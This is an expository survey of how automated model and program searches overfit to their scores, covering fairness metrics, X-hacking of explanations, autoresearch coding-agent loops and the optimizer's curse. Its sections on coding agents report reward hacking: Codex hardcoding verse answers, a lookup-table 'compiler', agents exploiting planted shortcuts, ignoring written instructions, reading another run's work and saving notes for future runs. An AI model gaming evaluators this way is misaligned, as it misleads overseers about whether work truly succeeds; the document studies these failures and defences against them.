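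Some of the measured unfairness is probably noise too. On Adult, the baseline's equalized odds gap was 0.99 out of a possible 1. This suggests the pipelines found all the high earners in some subgroup and none of them in another, which can easily happen when a subgroup contains only one or two high earners. Weerts and colleagues warn that measures based on the largest difference between groups tend to exaggerate disparities.

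The fairness-aware pipelines were also simpler, with more logistic regression and fewer of the large ensembles that dominated the baseline. Simões and Correia suggest that using less data helped fairness by balancing the groups. But the smallest groups made up almost the same share of the selected data as of the full data, and no experiment separates the effect of using less data from the effect of the new score.

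### Equally accurate models that treat groups differently

In the baseline runs, which did not score fairness, performance rose over the generations while the fairness measures hardly moved. The finished pipelines performed nearly equally well but differed widely in fairness. On the credit-card data, the standard deviation between runs was below 0.005 for MCC and 0.09 for the demographic parity gap. This is close to the *r* = 0 case in the first section, where the winner's side property is effectively a random draw.

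Accuracy counts a model's errors regardless of whom they affect. Two models might each make 100 errors on 1,000 people, 800 from one group and 200 from another. The first makes 80 errors in the large group and 20 in the small one, so both groups have an error rate of 10%. The second makes 50 in each, for error rates of about 6% and 25%. Both models are 90% accurate, so a search for accuracy would choose between them based on any tiny chance difference in their accuracy on the selection data.

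When models with the same accuracy give different answers about individual people, researchers call it predictive multiplicity. It can occur among models of the same kind. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes experiments that trained the same kinds of model repeatedly on different small samples. On many datasets, the gap in selection rates between groups varied much more than accuracy did. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that a group can therefore suffer because a developer happened to pick one of the less fair models from a set of equally accurate ones.

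People can also use a search to exploit this freedom on purpose. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) used AutoML to look for accurate models that also had a desired explanation. They measured explanations with SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the input features. For example, an organization accused of bias might want a model in which a protected characteristic appears unimportant.

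For each of 23 datasets, Sharma and colleagues trained an ordinary random forest and identified its most important feature. They then ran a standard AutoML tool for an hour and looked for more accurate models in which that feature was not among the top three. They found no such models on about a third of the datasets, while on about another third, nearly every more accurate model met the condition. When they set the search to lower the feature's importance as well as raise accuracy, it found a qualifying model within an hour on 15 datasets, and in under six minutes on 14 of them. In a longer experiment with 92 features, 12 hours of search found no acceptable model for 20 of them.

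The random forest used default settings, so beating it was not very hard, and the best possible models may leave less choice of explanation. That choice also depends on overlap between features, because a model can rely on either of two columns that carry much the same information. Sharma and colleagues note that if all the features were independent, nobody could change the explanation without changing the accuracy. A low SHAP value for sex is not evidence of fair treatment, because the model may be using occupation instead. The experiment shows that accuracy often does not determine the explanation, just as it often does not determine fairness.

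### Fairness from ordinary settings

The same freedom can help a team that wants a fairer model. In *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2020) trained models with randomly chosen settings to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Among their random forests, which all used the same training method and data, accepting an accuracy of 0.67 instead of 0.69 reduced the gap in selection rates between groups from 0.13 to 0.04.

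Their system, FairBO, looks for such settings by constrained optimization. From the settings tried so far, it builds one statistical model of the error and another of the unfairness, each with an estimate of its own uncertainty. For any new settings *x*, it then computes

$$\text{expected improvement}(x)\times P\big(\text{unfairness}(x)\le\epsilon\big)$$

and tries the settings with the highest value. The first factor is the expected reduction in error below that of the best model so far that meets the limit ε. The second is the probability that the new model will meet it. Until some model does, the search uses the second factor alone.

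Perrone and colleagues compared FairBO, applied to an ordinary linear model, with methods that build fairness into the training of linear models. Every method had 100 tries, and the selection rates of the two groups could differ by at most 10 percentage points. The table shows each method's error in percent.

| Method | Adult | German Credit | COMPAS (reoffending) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBO, ordinary settings only | 17.5 | 19.6 | 30.7 |
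| FERM | 16.4 | 18.5 | 28.5 |
| Zafar | 18.7 | 27.2 | 41.1 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 23.7 | 22.7 | 32.7 |

Weerts and colleagues describe this performance as comparable to or even better than that of fairness-aware methods, citing the method behind FERM as an example. But FERM has the lowest error on all three datasets, by one to two points. FairBO beats the other two purpose-built methods and, unlike FERM, works with any kind of model and any fairness measure.

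Fairness depended most on the settings that keep a model simple, such as the maximum depth of the trees in a random forest. Perrone and colleagues suggest that a simpler model is less able to tell the groups apart. They also point out that an extremely simplified model gives everyone the same answer and so meets every fairness definition. On Adult, random search found fair random forests only at 76% accuracy, which a model can reach by always predicting the lower income. FairBO found more accurate ones within the same fairness limit.

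In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) searched over the structure and settings of face recognition networks. They first trained 29 existing architectures in 355 runs on two collections of celebrity photographs, CelebA and VGGFace2. For each photograph, they counted how many pictures of other people the network placed closer to it than the nearest other picture of the same person. The rank disparity is the difference between the average counts for men and women. Among the reasonably accurate models, its correlation with the error rate was only 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2, so choosing models for accuracy would do little to reduce it.

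Dooley and colleagues then ran a multi-objective search over 729 architectures based on the most accurate existing design, the Dual Path Network. On VGGFace2, the winning architecture was modestly fairer than the original and very slightly less accurate, with a rank disparity of 0.23 compared with 0.27 and an error of 3.66% compared with 3.56%. By contrast, three standard methods for reducing bias, applied to the original network, each increased both its error and its disparity.

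One of the purpose-built methods deliberately mislabels some of the better-served group's training photographs. On CelebA, it lowered one searched network's disparity from 2.18 to 0.03, which Dooley and colleagues present as a 98.9% improvement. But it more than doubled the disparity of the other two searched networks and raised their error above 12%, so the improvement in one network is weak evidence that combining this method with searched networks works.

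### Repairing an unfair model

Nguyen, Biswas and Rajan (2023), in *Fix Fairness, Don't Ruin Accuracy*, use AutoML to repair a model that someone has already built. Their system, Fair-AutoML, replaces the model's settings and data steps to minimize

$$\beta\times\text{bias}+(1-\beta)\times(1-\text{accuracy}).$$

The main difficulty is choosing β. If it is too low, the search can ignore bias, and if it is too high, the best model is one that gives everyone the same answer. Fair-AutoML uses that useless model as a yardstick. It has no bias, and its accuracy $a_0$ is the share of the more common class. If the unfair model has accuracy $a_1$ and bias $f_1$, the search starts with

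$$\beta=\frac{a_1-a_0}{a_1-a_0+f_1},$$

the weight at which the unfair model and the useless one cost the same.

For example, suppose the unfair model has 85% accuracy and a bias of 0.18, and a model that always gives the more common answer has 76% accuracy. Then β is 0.09/0.27, or one third, and both models have a loss of 0.16. A candidate with 84% accuracy and a bias of 0.10 has a loss of 0.14, which is better than both. Each time the search finds such a candidate, it raises β slightly to give bias more weight. If it then fails to find another within a set number of tries, it undoes the last increase and keeps that β for the remaining time.

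Fair-AutoML also narrows the search to save time. Nguyen and colleagues collected 231 public datasets that record age, sex or race, and planned to store the ranges of settings that the best pipelines used on such data. For a new problem, the system finds the stored dataset with the most similar numbers of rows and columns, and searches only within the ranges stored for it.

They tested Fair-AutoML on 16 published models with four bias measures each, for a total of 64 cases. A repair counted as successful if it achieved a better trade-off than replacing a random share of the model's answers with one fixed answer, a test much like the random cancellation above. Fair-AutoML succeeded in 60 cases, and the best of six existing methods succeeded in 44. On average, the existing methods did worse than random replacement in 39% of cases. Even so, some of the successful repairs lowered accuracy by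 13 percentage points.

### From selection data to new people

A search that selects for fairness can also pick models that only look fair on the selection data. The risk is larger than for accuracy because each gap between groups depends on the smallest group. Suppose the selection data include 50 people from that group who would repay, and the model approves 80% of them. The standard error of that rate is 5.7 points. Perrone and colleagues limited the gap to as little as 5 points in some experiments, so chance alone could decide whether a model passed. They also reported errors on the same data they used to choose the settings, so their results don't show how well the chosen models would do on new people.

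*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) tests on held-out data whether searching for less discriminatory models reduces the disparity between groups. Every search method produced a statistically significant reduction for every type of model on the Adult dataset, which has tens of thousands of records. None of the reductions was significant on German Credit, which has only 1,000 records and had very little disparity to begin with. Even a search that reliably reduced disparity on new data could make a firm more likely to pass over the model that later turned out to be the fairest, so a firm that rejected such a model may have searched in good faith.

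The gains in the face-recognition study mostly carried over. On the CelebA test photographs, the searched networks still did better on both measures than every competitor with an error below 10%. They also had smaller disparities by race and age on other collections, although the search had considered only gender.

*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* proposes that a firm estimate an upper limit on the gain from further retraining and stop once that limit falls below a level chosen in advance. The firm then has a record of why it stopped.

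### When the metric is satisfied

Weerts and colleagues object that a model can satisfy a fairness metric without treating people fairly. An employer can achieve demographic parity by inviting the least qualified women to interviews, where they will probably fail. A model can also equalize false positive rates by making more mistakes about the better-treated group. Weerts and colleagues think such extreme solutions are unlikely to reach the Pareto front because they sacrifice accuracy, but milder versions could be hard to notice.

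Biased labels are harder to guard against. A model of reoffending usually learns from arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. If the police arrest one group more often for the same behavior, a model can satisfy equalized odds with respect to arrests and still treat that group unfairly. Held-out data would not expose this, since its labels have the same bias. Pfisterer, Coors and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Automatic Machine Learning with AutoxgboostMC*, presented an early AutoML system that could include fairness in its score. They later added a statement that mathematical criteria alone cannot achieve fairness and that developers must also examine how the data came about.

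The objection also applies to the evidence from standard datasets. Weerts and colleagues say that good results on existing benchmarks, including COMPAS, should not count as progress in fairness because the benchmarks are too far removed from real decisions. By that standard, the experiments on Adult, German Credit and COMPAS show that a search can change a chosen metric, but not that anyone would receive a fairer decision.

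Weerts and colleagues still think developers should measure fairness, since stopping would leave current practice as it is. They want people to choose the metrics together with those affected, and to consider changes outside the model. For example, a court worried about wrongly labeling defendants as dangerous could look for a model with fewer false positives. It could also send the defendants the model flags to a community program instead of jail, which would make each false positive less harmful.

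## Coding agents left alone to raise one score

The AutoML systems in the previous section chose among models, data-processing steps and settings that people had listed in advance. A coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, doesn't need such a list. In 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a script of about 630 lines that lets an agent work unsupervised to improve the training of a small language model.

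The agent reads a file of instructions and a log of earlier attempts, edits the training code and runs it for five minutes. An evaluator that the agent may not change then scores the trained model on data kept out of training. If the score has improved, the edit stays. If not, the code goes back to its last version and the agent tries something else. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*, describe the rule for keeping an edit, which amounts to

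$$m(P')-m(P)>\epsilon,$$

where *P* is the current program, *P′* the edited one, *m* the score and ε a margin that guards against noise.

Autoresearch keeps only one program, whereas RankEvolve stored hundreds. If an edit halves the running time but slightly lowers the score, the loop undoes it.

### Books in ever smaller groups

In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) report on more than 220 such experiments they ran over twelve weeks at Amazon, on two systems that help recommend books. One of the systems sorts millions of books into a hierarchy of groups.

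Each book starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar books. A neural network compresses it, and the system finds the closest match in a codebook, a numbered list of typical patterns. It records the number of that match, subtracts the pattern and compares what remains with a second codebook, then a third. Books with the same first number form a broad group, which the second number divides into narrower ones.

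The headline score was weighted coherence,

$$0.5\,L_1+0.3\,L_2+0.2\,L_3,$$

where $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$ are the average cosine similarities between books in the same group at the first, second and third levels. Cosine similarity is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for two that are at right angles. The first level has the largest weight because customers most often meet books that share only their first number. Assigning books at random scores 0.26, and a version that engineers had tuned by hand for two or three days scored 0.348.

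The agent found that larger codebooks raise this score. If there are ten million books and each codebook has 100 entries, the third level has room for 100³, or one million, groups, with an average of ten books in each. With 1,000 entries per codebook, it has room for a billion groups, a hundred for every book. Smaller groups contain more similar books, so coherence rises, but Chandran and colleagues saw the deep levels collapse into groups of a single book, which made the hierarchy useless for browsing.

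They responded by limiting the number of levels and adding two measures, genre purity (how far the books in a group share a genre) and median group size. Between runs, people also changed the data the agent worked with.

| Phase | What people changed | Best weighted coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.348 |
| 1 | Nothing; the agent explored designs | 0.691 |
| 2 | Ten million books, genre purity added | 0.692 |
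| 3 | Embeddings from the books' content only | 0.633 |
| 4 | Embeddings from content and customer behavior | 0.735 |

The score more than doubled, but 89% of the rise came in the first phase, before genre purity counted. The agent's changes in that phase included larger codebooks and a deeper network, and Chandran and colleagues don't separate their effects. Part of the improvement may therefore be the effect that the guardrails were meant to stop. The embeddings also changed between phases, so scores from different phases are not strictly comparable if the evaluator measured similarity in the system's current embeddings.

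### Whether the targets conflict

Chandran and colleagues wanted a candidate that met their targets for coherence, genre purity and median group size. In 15 runs with more than 150 experiments, no candidate met all three. They conclude that the conflict between the targets is structural and that tuning would not remove it.

Arithmetic explains part of the conflict. With a fixed number of books, larger groups mean fewer groups, and the books in each are usually less similar. But meeting both targets may still be possible, depending on how high they are, and the paper gives no figures for them. The arithmetic also doesn't explain the conflict between coherence and genre purity, which the paper calls structural too.

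The search was also poorly suited to finding a candidate that met all three targets. The agent could see the added measures, but Chandran and colleagues note that "a single optimization target remained". A search for the highest coherence can pass over an acceptable compromise or never come near one.

About a third of the experiments produced nothing useful, so the total is less impressive than it looks. If 100 independent random candidates had all missed the targets, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of possible candidates would meet them. In a large search space, that could still be many candidates. The agent's candidates were also neither random nor independent, because it built on earlier winners and sometimes repeated failed experiments.

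The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a search for coherence, with this kind of model and these embeddings, did not reach these targets. A fairer test would score each candidate on whichever property is furthest from its target, much as Lin and colleagues scored programs mainly on the smaller of two gains. The Amazon team instead designed a fixed processing step that runs after the model. The agent could not have proposed this step because it could change only the model.

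### A gap that nobody asked the agent to close

Amazon's other system finds books similar to one a customer has bought. Its main score was Recall@6, measured here as how often the six most similar books include the customer's next purchase. Four weeks of manual engineering had brought it to 3.79%. The agents, which could rewrite the whole training script, reached 6.90% on the best evaluation date and averaged 6.18% over 11 dates.

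The hand-built version learned from books that the same customers had bought. Only about 17% of the books had such a link to another, and the system left the rest out of its index, so it could never recommend them. During an experiment on something else, the agent noticed the gap and added a fallback that computes an embedding from a book's text when there are no purchase data, and the next index covered every book. The agent's instructions did not mention coverage, but they included statistics about the data that showed the gap.

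So an agent with a single score can still improve something the score leaves out, but one event in more than 60 experiments doesn't show how often this happens. The fallback did not raise Recall@6, and Chandran and colleagues note that coverage and recall trade off against each other. A loop that keeps only higher-scoring programs should have discarded the fallback, and they do not explain how it survived. Another change in the same experiment may have raised recall, or a person may have stepped in. In RankEvolve, the programs did not stay fast even though latency figures were visible.

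In *Self-EvolveRec*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of extra information more systematically. Their search selects recommender programs for accuracy but also gives the agent written complaints from simulated users and measurements of the model's internals. They compared it with AlphaEvolve, a program-evolution system from Google DeepMind, which they ran on the accuracy score alone. A separate group of simulated users then rated the resulting recommendations from 1 to 10. For music CDs, with the well-known recommender SASRec as the starting program, satisfaction was 4.61 at the start, 4.38 after AlphaEvolve and 5.05 after their own search.

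In that case AlphaEvolve's program was also slightly less accurate than the original on held-out data. Starting from a simpler recommender for electronics, AlphaEvolve raised nDCG@5 from 0.108 to 0.118 and lowered satisfaction from 4.32 to 4.27. The search with complaints raised nDCG@5 to 0.191 and satisfaction to 4.35. The complaints clearly helped accuracy, but the evidence that they protected satisfaction is weaker, because the differences in satisfaction are very small and the users are language models.

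### Memorized verses

Amazon's agent exploited a weakness in what its score measured. An agent can also exploit the particular examples it is scored on, as Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) found in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*. They build an app that checks whether people have memorized the Quran correctly. The app must identify the recited verses from an error-filled speech transcript, divide the transcript by verse, and reject recordings that are not recitation.

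The headline score sums the errors on these three tasks, so lower is better. A program that rejects everything scores 2. Two agents, Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-5.5), each started from such a program and had an hour or 30 experiments, whichever came first. Each agent made three runs on the same 258 recordings.

| Run | Error | Experiments | Lines of code | Hardcoded verse ids |
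|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 0.0875 | 13 | 202 | 0 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0852 | 12 | 292 | 0 |
| Claude 3 | 0.0621 | 13 | 341 | 0 |
| Codex 1 | 0.0061 | 30 | 456 | 39 |
| Codex 2 | 0.0101 | 16 | 387 | 19 |
| Codex 3 | 0.0050 | 22 | 486 | 41 |

Claude's mean error was 0.078 and Codex's was 0.007. All six runs arrived at the same general method, which standardizes the spelling, uses short word sequences to find the right chapter, and then aligns the transcript with the text. Claude stopped after about 13 experiments. At 13 experiments, Codex was only modestly ahead, with errors between 0.026 and 0.044.

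Codex gained the rest of its lead by writing special cases for the recordings it still got wrong. One program contains a garbled transcript and the verse to return for it. Claude refused to add such cases and stopped when it judged that it could not fix the remaining errors. The count of hardcoded ids includes any legitimate constants in Codex's programs, so it may somewhat overstate how much Codex memorized.

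Two of Codex's programs had errors of 0.006 and 0.005, lower than the error of about 0.008 from submitting the correct answers. The correct answers had some error because the labels of two recordings were inconsistent.

The instructions did not forbid this. The evaluator scored programs on the same recordings the agent was working on, and after each failure it printed the expected verse ids. The score did not measure the secondary objective, which was a program that works on new recordings.

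### The same task with a hidden test

For a second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues held out 107 recordings and let the agents work on the other 151. The evaluator no longer printed the expected answers. In the instructions, the researchers told both agents about the hidden test and warned that memorized answers would not help there. Each run started in a fresh copy of the project, without access to other runs.

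None of the new Codex programs contained a hardcoded verse id. The right-hand column leaves out errors in rejecting recordings that were not recitation.

| Run | Error on the agent's own data | Held-out error | Held-out error, verses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Claude 2 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Claude 3 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Codex 1 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
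| Codex 2 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.088 |
| Codex 3 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

Codex's second program has a high total error because it accepted one recording that was not recitation. The held-out data contained only two such recordings, so this one mistake added 0.5 to the error. On the verses alone, Codex's average error was 0.085 and Claude's was 0.121. Askarbekuly and colleagues had expected Codex's method to transfer badly, but on this measure it transferred better than Claude's.

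Three runs per agent are too few to show which agent is better. Claude's best program beat two of Codex's three. Codex wins seven of the nine possible pairings of a Codex run with a Claude run, but two equally good agents would produce a result at least that favorable to Codex one time in five. Codex's results were more consistent, though that comparison is also based on only three runs per agent.

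The study also cannot show which change stopped the memorizing, because four things changed at once. Askarbekuly and colleagues conclude that it vanished "with one paragraph of disclosure", which is more than the experiment can establish. Elsewhere in the paper they credit the changes together and call for a study that varies only the disclosure. Memorizing would still have lowered the error used to keep or discard edits, since the loop still measured that error on the agent's own 151 recordings. Separating the runs prevents copying between them but does little to prevent memorizing. The missing answers and the warning are therefore the most likely causes.

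The best program has replaced a pipeline in the app that the team built by hand over months. Its held-out error was 0.079, compared with 0.760 for the old pipeline. Most of that difference again comes from one non-recitation recording that the old pipeline failed to reject. On the verses alone, the new program's error is about a third of the old one's. The team also chose the program for its held-out score, so the comparison probably overstates its advantage slightly.

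### A preference for simpler programs

The loop's instructions also told the agents to prefer the simpler of two equally good solutions. This rule applies only when two scores are equal, which was probably rare. The error depends on the share of words that a program assigns to the right verse, averaged over the recordings, so moving a single word to another verse usually changes it. Two programs tie only if they give the same answers or their differences happen to cancel out. Under this rule, an agent could justify deleting code that does nothing, but it had no reason to reject a hundred extra lines that lowered the error by 0.001.

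The program lengths in the first study fit this explanation. The longer the program, the lower its error, both across all six programs and within each agent's runs. Under the same rule, Codex's programs averaged 443 lines and Claude's 278. Claude's were probably shorter because it stopped early and refused to add special cases. This is an inference from six programs, and no run left out the rule for comparison.

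Exact ties are much more common when the score is a count. *TDAD* (2026) describes a similar loop that improves a tool for coding agents. The score is the number of software problems an agent then solves, out of 5 to 25. With ten problems, only eleven scores are possible. The loop keeps edits that leave the score unchanged so that the search can explore. A rule favoring simpler code would have had many more chances to apply there. The most useful edit was a simplification that cut an instruction file from 107 lines to 20.

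Requiring an edit to improve the score by more than a noise margin does not favor simpler programs either. If a shorter program scores about the same as the current one, the loop discards it. For simplicity to matter more often, the loop would have to treat near-ties as ties, as the lexicographic method in a later section does.

### Instructions in words and checks in the evaluator

At Amazon, a coding agent disregarded written instructions even when following them would have helped the score. The instructions for the book-grouping system said that training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) causes overfitting and that the agent should not test it again. The agent tested it at least six times across several runs. Chandran and colleagues attribute this to the agent's limited memory and its tendency to argue that the context was different this time.

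Instructions are less reliable when breaking them raises the score. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents prediction tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the public score but failed on hidden data. In one task, the same users or devices appeared in the training data and the public test data, so an agent could look up part of the answer instead of predicting it. The final program exploited the shortcut in 60.2% of runs. A warning in the prompt against such methods lowered the figure to 54.0%. The effect ranged from a drop of 24 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to a rise of 8 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and four of the seven agents showed no significant change. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they recorded it did not help.

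The wording of an agent's instructions can have a larger effect on choices that the score leaves open. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) added a statement of values, a sentence or two long, to an agent's instructions and ran it on six programming tasks, ten times for each statement. On every task, a statement favoring bold change led to longer and more complex programs on average than no statement, and a cautious one led to shorter programs. Across the tasks, the cautious agents also scored lower on held-out data than agents without a statement, and the bold ones scored higher.

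An instruction to simplify code can work better when it comes with measurements. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) measured the complexity of an agent's code after each edit by counting the independent paths through every function. They then sent the agent a list of the functions it had just changed that had more than 6 paths, and asked it to simplify them. In one benchmark, where agents repeatedly extend their own programs, functions with more than 10 paths accounted for 43% of the complexity of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's code when it received only a general reminder, and almost none when it received the measurements. Correctness on held-out tests did not clearly change for any of the four models, though one analysis of the same benchmark does not rule out a small loss when agents also received reports on test coverage.

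The agents seem to have achieved much of this by splitting long functions into pieces. When Chapados and colleagues merged the pieces back together, only 8% to 18% of the difference remained for three of the models. But total branching in those models' code fell by 14% to 21%, so some of the simplification was real. When the reports included only lines of code that the agent's tests had missed, complexity became more concentrated for the same three models, which shows that feedback on one unscored property can make another worse.

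A check in the evaluator works whether or not the agent cooperates. The loop described in *TDAD* immediately reverts any edit that fails the unit tests, however many problems it might have solved. But agents can pass visible tests without doing the job. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents visible tests of single features and withheld tests that combined them. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the visible test inputs in a table.

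For Codex, keeping whichever program had the best visible score, as autoresearch does, led to the largest gap between visible and hidden results. For another agent, OpenCode, a tree search had the largest gap, so autoresearch's rule is not consistently the worst. Zhao and colleagues treat the entire gap as reward hacking, meaning that the agent games its score. Some of it is probably ordinary failure, because combining features is harder and weaker models had larger gaps.

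He and colleagues hide part of the evaluation from the agent. In their ordinary autoresearch loops, gains on the agent's own score were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as gains on separate data by the 300th iteration. Their method compares the two gains every ten iterations. If the gap is too large, it restores the last version that passed and notifies the agent without revealing the hidden score. When this check was combined with two measures that make the agent's edits more varied, the share of the gain that carried over to data that no part of the loop had used was 84% higher than in the ordinary loop.

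Hidden data have to be out of the agent's reach, since asking it not to look may not be enough. While preparing the second recitation study, Askarbekuly and colleagues found that a Codex run had read a Claude run's unfinished program through a shared version history. Claude had also twice saved notes for "future runs" in its own long-term memory. The researchers discarded the contaminated runs and started again, giving each run its own copy of the project with no earlier logs or test data.

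## Hotel search with three objectives and noisy scores

The coding agents in the previous section kept or discarded each program based on one score. In *EvoRank*, Patel and Patel (2026) had a language model write programs that rank hotels, and scored each program on three objectives. The first objective, relevance, is the nDCG@10 of the ranked list when a booked hotel counts 5, a clicked one 1 and any other 0. The second is a similar score for bookings. The third, revenue, gives more weight to expensive bookings.

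The data come from 399,000 searches on the travel site Expedia, which released them for a competition in 2013. Patel and Patel held out about 60,000 searches. To keep each test under 40 seconds, they had the automated search train and score its candidates on a selection set of 8,000 hotel searches.

### What a Pareto archive keeps

EvoRank stores its programs in a Pareto archive, which holds the Pareto front of everything found so far. A program that raises relevance and lowers revenue can enter the archive, but it can't push out a program with higher revenue, as it could in a store ordered by relevance alone.

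EvoRank falls back on a single-number score as a tie-breaker to choose among the members of its archive. Test code for the underlying software, which JustinTX posted as *test_adaevolve_multiobjective.py*, includes one program with accuracy 0.95 and latency 90 and another with accuracy 0.90 and latency 10. Both stay on the front, but the software returns the first as the best program because the test sets accuracy as the deciding score. A team that takes only the "best" program will get the slow one and would have to look through the archive to find the fast one.

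A single number may also affect how the search divides its budget. EvoRank uses the AdaEvolve method, which keeps several populations of programs. The version described in *AdaEvolve* (2026) gives more of the budget to populations that have recently raised a single fitness score.

### A search that selected luck

In their first campaign, Patel and Patel let the language model change the training objective of LambdaMART, a standard ranking method. LambdaMART builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. For every pair of hotels in which one should rank higher, it pushes their scores apart, and it pushes harder if swapping the two would change nDCG more. The language model could rewrite the rule for these pushes, but not the features or the training settings.

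Scores on the selection data rose steadily, but on the held-out searches the best evolved rule beat its starting program by only 0.0002 nDCG@10, which is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.76). Random search with the same budget did at least as well, and LambdaMART with its original rule and tuned hyperparameters beat every evolved version.

Patel and Patel found the reason by removing parts of the evolved rules one at a time. Each part changed nDCG@10 by between 0.0005 and 0.008, mostly by less than 0.005. The selection score had a 95% margin of error of ±0.007 to 0.009, so most real improvements were smaller than the noise. The margins for bookings and revenue were wider still.

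Expert knowledge in the prompt made the search faster and gave it a better three-objective front in every run, but held-out results stayed the same. The removal tests were more useful because they showed, in five evaluations, that part of the best rule was harmful. Replacing that part with a constant improved all three objectives.

### Why the best of many noisy scores is too high

Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose each candidate *i* has a true quality $v_i$ and a measured score $\tilde v_i$, and that the errors average zero for every candidate. Let *w* be the candidate with the highest measured score and *b* the one that is truly best. Then

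$$\tilde v_w - v_w \;\ge\; \tilde v_b - v_w \;\ge\; \tilde v_b - v_b .$$

The first step holds because *w* has the highest score, and the second because *b* has the highest true quality. The right-hand side averages zero because the measurements don't affect which candidate is truly best. So the winner's score is, on average, too high or at best correct. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives this proof, which works for any distribution of errors with mean zero.

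The formula from the first section gives the size of the effect if we treat true quality as the side property. Let true quality have standard deviation *s* among the candidates and let the noise have standard deviation *e*, both normal and independent. The winner's measured lead over the average candidate is then $m(n)\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$, and a share $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$ of it is real. For 50 candidates, *m(n)* is 2.25. A margin of ±0.008 corresponds to a noise of about 0.004, which gives these results:

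| Spread in true nDCG@10 (*s*) | Winner's measured lead | Winner's real lead | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0090 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.002 | 0.0101 | 0.0020 | 20% |
| 0.004 | 0.0127 | 0.0064 | 50% |
| 0.008 | 0.0201 | 0.0161 | 80% |

The measured lead in the second row is barely larger than in the first, where all the programs are equally good. A team that sees only selection scores can hardly tell the two cases apart. The table somewhat exaggerates the problem because it assumes independent errors. Programs scored on the same searches share part of their error, and that part doesn't favor any of them.

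The overstatement shrinks as the candidates' true values get further apart. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for three candidates with evenly spaced true values. The winner's score is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the noise when the true values are equal, by 0.54 when neighboring values are one standard deviation apart, and by 0.07 when they are three standard deviations apart.

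Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in loops where a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a version that scores better. With 16 test questions, reused in every round, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points above held-out accuracy. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Stricter rules for accepting a change did not produce better final instructions than keeping whatever scored higher. A version whose score was inflated by luck may also block better versions later, since they have to beat that score, but Hu and Tang could not establish how much improvement this prevents.

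Two methods made the reported gain more accurate on average. With 16 questions, reducing each winner's lead to the share estimated to be real brought the average gain within 0.6 points of the held-out figure, compared with 5.0 points without the correction. Testing the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions also removed the average bias, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

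The damage is usually mild in ordinary hyperparameter tuning. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalyzed tuning runs from seven large studies, excluding runs in which tuning had produced almost no improvement at any point. In about 60% of the remaining runs, the final settings did as well on test data as any that had ranked first earlier in the run. In about 10%, they did worse than the settings the run had started with.

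Held-out data can show that a high score was luck, but they can't reveal a fault in the evaluator if the same evaluator scores both sets of data. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran AdaEvolve forty times on the task of finding a fast schedule for 100 database transactions. Two runs produced programs that scheduled one transaction and dropped the other 99, and the evaluator gave the better of these programs about four times the best earlier score. The more runs a team makes, the more likely it is that one of them will exploit such a fault.

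### Three objectives can all look better at once

Suppose 50 programs are equally good on three objectives, each with independent noise of 0.004, and the search picks the program with the highest average. The noise in the average is 0.004/√3, or 0.0023, so the winner's average is too high by 2.25 × 0.0023 = 0.0052. Each of its three scores is too high by 0.0052 on average. The team sees relevance, bookings and revenue all rise and may take the agreement as confirmation, although nothing has improved.

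In hotel search, the errors in the three scores are correlated because one lucky booking raises all of them. This makes the overstatement larger, up to 0.009 on each objective if the errors are perfectly correlated. An objective that isn't used for selection can also look better by luck if its errors are correlated with those of the objectives that are.

A Pareto archive doesn't prevent this, since it compares the same noisy scores. If 50 equally good programs have independent noise on three objectives, about 11 will be on the Pareto front on average. With five objectives, about 28 will. Google Cloud's *Multi-objective optimization*, a guide to the AlphaEvolve system, warns that with too many metrics, almost every program is ahead on at least one, and the search spends most of its time on trivial or noisy ones. It recommends using three to five metrics. Choosing the program with the highest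 measured revenue from the archive overstates revenue as much as choosing from all 50 would, since both pick the same program.

Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) show in *Mind the Gap* that a front can improve on selection data and get worse on new data. They tuned a random forest on the German Credit data for precision (the share of its positive predictions that are right) and recall. They measured each front by its hypervolume, the area of possible results that it matches or beats. As the search went from 200 to 500 tries, hypervolume on the selection data rose from 0.643 to 0.656. A cautious version of the measure, based on the front's worst-performing members, fell from 0.606 to 0.572 on test data. The scores were very noisy because the dataset is small.

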